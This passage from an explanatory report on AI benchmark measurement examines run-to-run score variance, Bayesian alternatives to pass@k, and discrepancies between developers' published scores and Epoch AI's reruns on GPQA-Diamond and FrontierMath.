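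They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and their reruns show why. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Over ten runs on AIME'24, the starting model averaged 28.7% and OpenRS1 28.9%. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, with an average of 37.0%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters and saw AIME'24 scores differ by up to 8 points. Some of the difference was probably due to chance. If each score was an average of ten runs, as in most of their experiments, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of the five scores more than 4 points apart for a model as variable as OpenRS1.

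*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reran the same set-up for four models on three benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem. The 12 pairs of scores differed by 0 to 1.4 points. Gaps of this size are expected by chance, because the difference between two such averages on 30 problems can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

Sun and colleagues used each of these gaps as the baseline for judging other changes, such as splitting the model across two chips. The gaps are poor baselines because four of the 12 were 0.0 by luck, and almost any second result would exceed those. The larger effects they report are more convincing. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer on GPQA-Diamond mostly moved scores by more than 5 points, while luck in 64 attempts could give the gap a standard error of at most 0.6.

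They also found that when every attempt used the same seed, 16 attempts gave little more information than one. The smallest model's average stopped changing after the first attempt in 37 of 48 tests. An outsider who fixes the seed this way should therefore not divide the variance by 16.

Agents' scores also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the wording first differed at the 94th token, and only one run solved the task.

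The latest of these measurements comes from *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models. The developers ran the models three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation was on AA-LCR-Ar, a test of 100 questions about long documents.

The table compares these measurements with the largest standard deviation that independent luck could produce with one attempt per item.

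| Benchmark | Items | Measured standard deviation between runs | Largest possible from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 30 | 4.8 points | 9.1 points |
| AA-LCR-Ar (Jais 3 models) | 100 | 3.1 on average, up to 4.2 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (12 agent set-ups) | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8, median 1.5 | 2.2 points |
| ArabicMMLU (Jais 3 models) | about 14,000 | 0.2 or less on average | 0.4 points |

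The number of items largely determines how much scores vary between runs. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value. With ten runs, it is probably between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

Bjarnason and colleagues used their median standard deviation of 1.5 points to calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Each agent needs 36 runs for a difference of 1 point, nine for 2 points and two for 5 points. An outsider cannot change the number of runs the developer made. If the developer averaged ten, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outsider needs eight runs for the same chance of detecting a 2-point difference. For a 1-point difference, no number of new runs is enough, because the developer's average is too noisy.

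Error bars of this kind leave out technical failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which reports results on very hard mathematics problems, lists Grok 4 at 2%, plus or minus 2. The model solved one of 48 problems, and network or server errors affected eight others. If it had solved all eight, its score would have been 19%. In separate tests of open models, Epoch AI found that some companies hosting the models returned empty or cut-off answers. More attempts through the same company would shrink the error bar without correcting the score for these failures.

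### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the test, and updates it with the results. Their default prior treats every success chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for an item is

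(c + 1) / (n + 2),

and the overall score is the average over the items. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior is right. It can handle partial credit by giving each kind of result a weight.

One advantage of the Bayesian estimate is that it gives an item with no successes in five attempts a value of 1/7 and some uncertainty, whereas the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero. Hariri and colleagues also report that rankings settle sooner with the Bayesian estimate. They ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of competition problems and counted how many runs it took before the ranking matched the final one and stopped changing.

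| Benchmark | Bayesian estimate | Best pass@k score |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT'25 | 44.2 runs | 69.5 runs |
| BrUMO'25 | 27.1 runs | 48.5 runs |

On AIME'25, 80 runs were not enough to produce a stable ranking.

This comparison favours the Bayesian estimate because the final ranking was the method's own ranking after 80 runs, which is the same as ranking by average success. Pass@8 measures something different, so its true ranking may differ. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with the default prior and equal numbers of attempts, their estimate always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. The faster rankings therefore come from measuring pass@1 instead of pass@k, and anyone can get them by averaging, though the Bayesian method also provides the interval. Hariri and colleagues also object that the variance of pass@k has no exact formula, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived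 one.

The method can make a rerun seem to disagree with the original when their observed success rates are the same, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0.5, and pulls harder when there are fewer attempts. If a developer with 64 attempts per item and an outsider with one both observe 80% success, their Bayesian scores are 79.1% and 60%. On 30 items, this difference would be significant under the proposed test. They should convert their estimates back to plain averages before comparing them.

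Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older or related model as the prior. In their simulations, this helped when the new model had few attempts, but 16 prior attempts per item eventually made the ranking worse. An outsider checking a developer's score should never use the developer's results as the prior, because that would bias the rerun towards agreement.

They also advise against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. If two scores each have a standard error of 2 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.8 points, while a direct test detects a gap of 5.5 points. The overlap rule is cautious for naming a winner, but it is poorly suited to checking a rerun because it makes real discrepancies easier to miss.

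### Developers' GPQA scores and Epoch AI's reruns

Epoch AI compared its GPQA-Diamond scores with those of eight developers, using the best model it had tested from each. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. No developer's score differed from Epoch AI's by more than Epoch AI's standard error would explain. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

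The last column of the table adds a 90% interval for each gap, calculated from Epoch AI's standard errors.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | −2.4 to 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | −3.6 to 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −5.5 to 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 to 7.4 |
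| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −2.7 to 5.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 | −4.0 to 4.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −7.1 to 1.7 |

With a margin of 5 points, only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 pass an equivalence test. For the other five models, the comparison finds no difference, but this does not show that the rerun scores match the originals.

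The standard errors are probably much too large for this purpose. With 16 attempts at each of the 198 questions, random variation between attempts could produce a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so errors of 2 to 3.2 points must come mostly from the choice of questions, which was the same on both sides. If the developers and Epoch AI had each made 16 attempts per question, all eight gaps would pass the test at 5 points. The data therefore support Epoch AI's conclusion better than its own test does, although the comparison omits how many attempts the developers made.

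Epoch AI notes that developers could inflate their scores with majority votes and finds no evidence that they did, but its test could not have detected a small inflation. For GPT-5, a 4-point gain from majority voting would still have been within the range expected by chance. Six of the seven developer-published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If neither side tended to score higher, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher.

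### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% when it announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent* (2025).

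Chance cannot explain this gap of about 15 points. If OpenAI made one attempt at each of 180 problems and Epoch AI made one at each of 290, the standard error of the gap would be at most 3.7 points. But the two runs may have used different aggregation rules, and they differed in at least four other ways.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version before release | Released version, tuned for chat and products |
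| Computing per problem | "Aggressive test-time compute settings" | Apparently at most 100,000 tokens |
| Agent software | Internal, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own, with Python |
| Problems | Possibly 180, from the November 2024 version | 290, from the February 2025 version |
| Aggregation rule for the headline score | Not stated | Share of problems solved, apparently with one attempt each |

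The quotation is from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The token limit is inferred from Epoch AI's list of changes, which records a tenfold increase in November 2025 to the current million tokens.

There is good evidence that the model changed. In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou says the company had optimised the released version for cost and usefulness, and that its results might differ from the December version's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, found the released model significantly worse than the December preview.

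If the later set included all the earlier problems, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. At 25%, o3 solved about 45 of the earlier 180, so it would have scored about 15.5% on the later 290 even if it had failed every added problem. The change may still explain part of the gap. OpenAI also had more access to the problems than other developers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of them and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. A separate score on those 50 would help show whether that access mattered.

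A different aggregation rule is also plausible. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. If the o3 chart followed the same convention as the o1 chart described earlier, the lower score would be from single attempts and the higher one from a majority vote, and Epoch AI's result would agree with the comparable score. But Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote that the organisation did not know what the higher scores meant, and listed extreme computing, tools, agent software and majority vote as possible factors.

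A score of 25.2% cannot come from one right-or-wrong result for each of 180 problems, since the nearest possible scores are 25.0% and 25.6%. OpenAI therefore either averaged several results per problem or used a different number of problems. Any averaged results could have been single attempts or votes, so the score does not show which rule OpenAI used.

A gap this large can arise without a vote, as it did with the smaller model o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI said that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11% with its own agent software. Glazer, who had read the reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long and said the model often caught and corrected its own mistakes. More computing per attempt, better software or different problems could therefore have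 produced most of o3's gap as well.

The published evidence is not enough to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. Isolating it would require running one version of o3 many times on the same problems, with the same token limit and agent, and then scoring the same attempts by both mean success and majority vote. The difference between the two scores would be the effect of the rule.

Repeating either original run would now also require the old problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A score on the corrected set would be a better measure of mathematical ability, but it could not confirm the 25.2% or the 10%.
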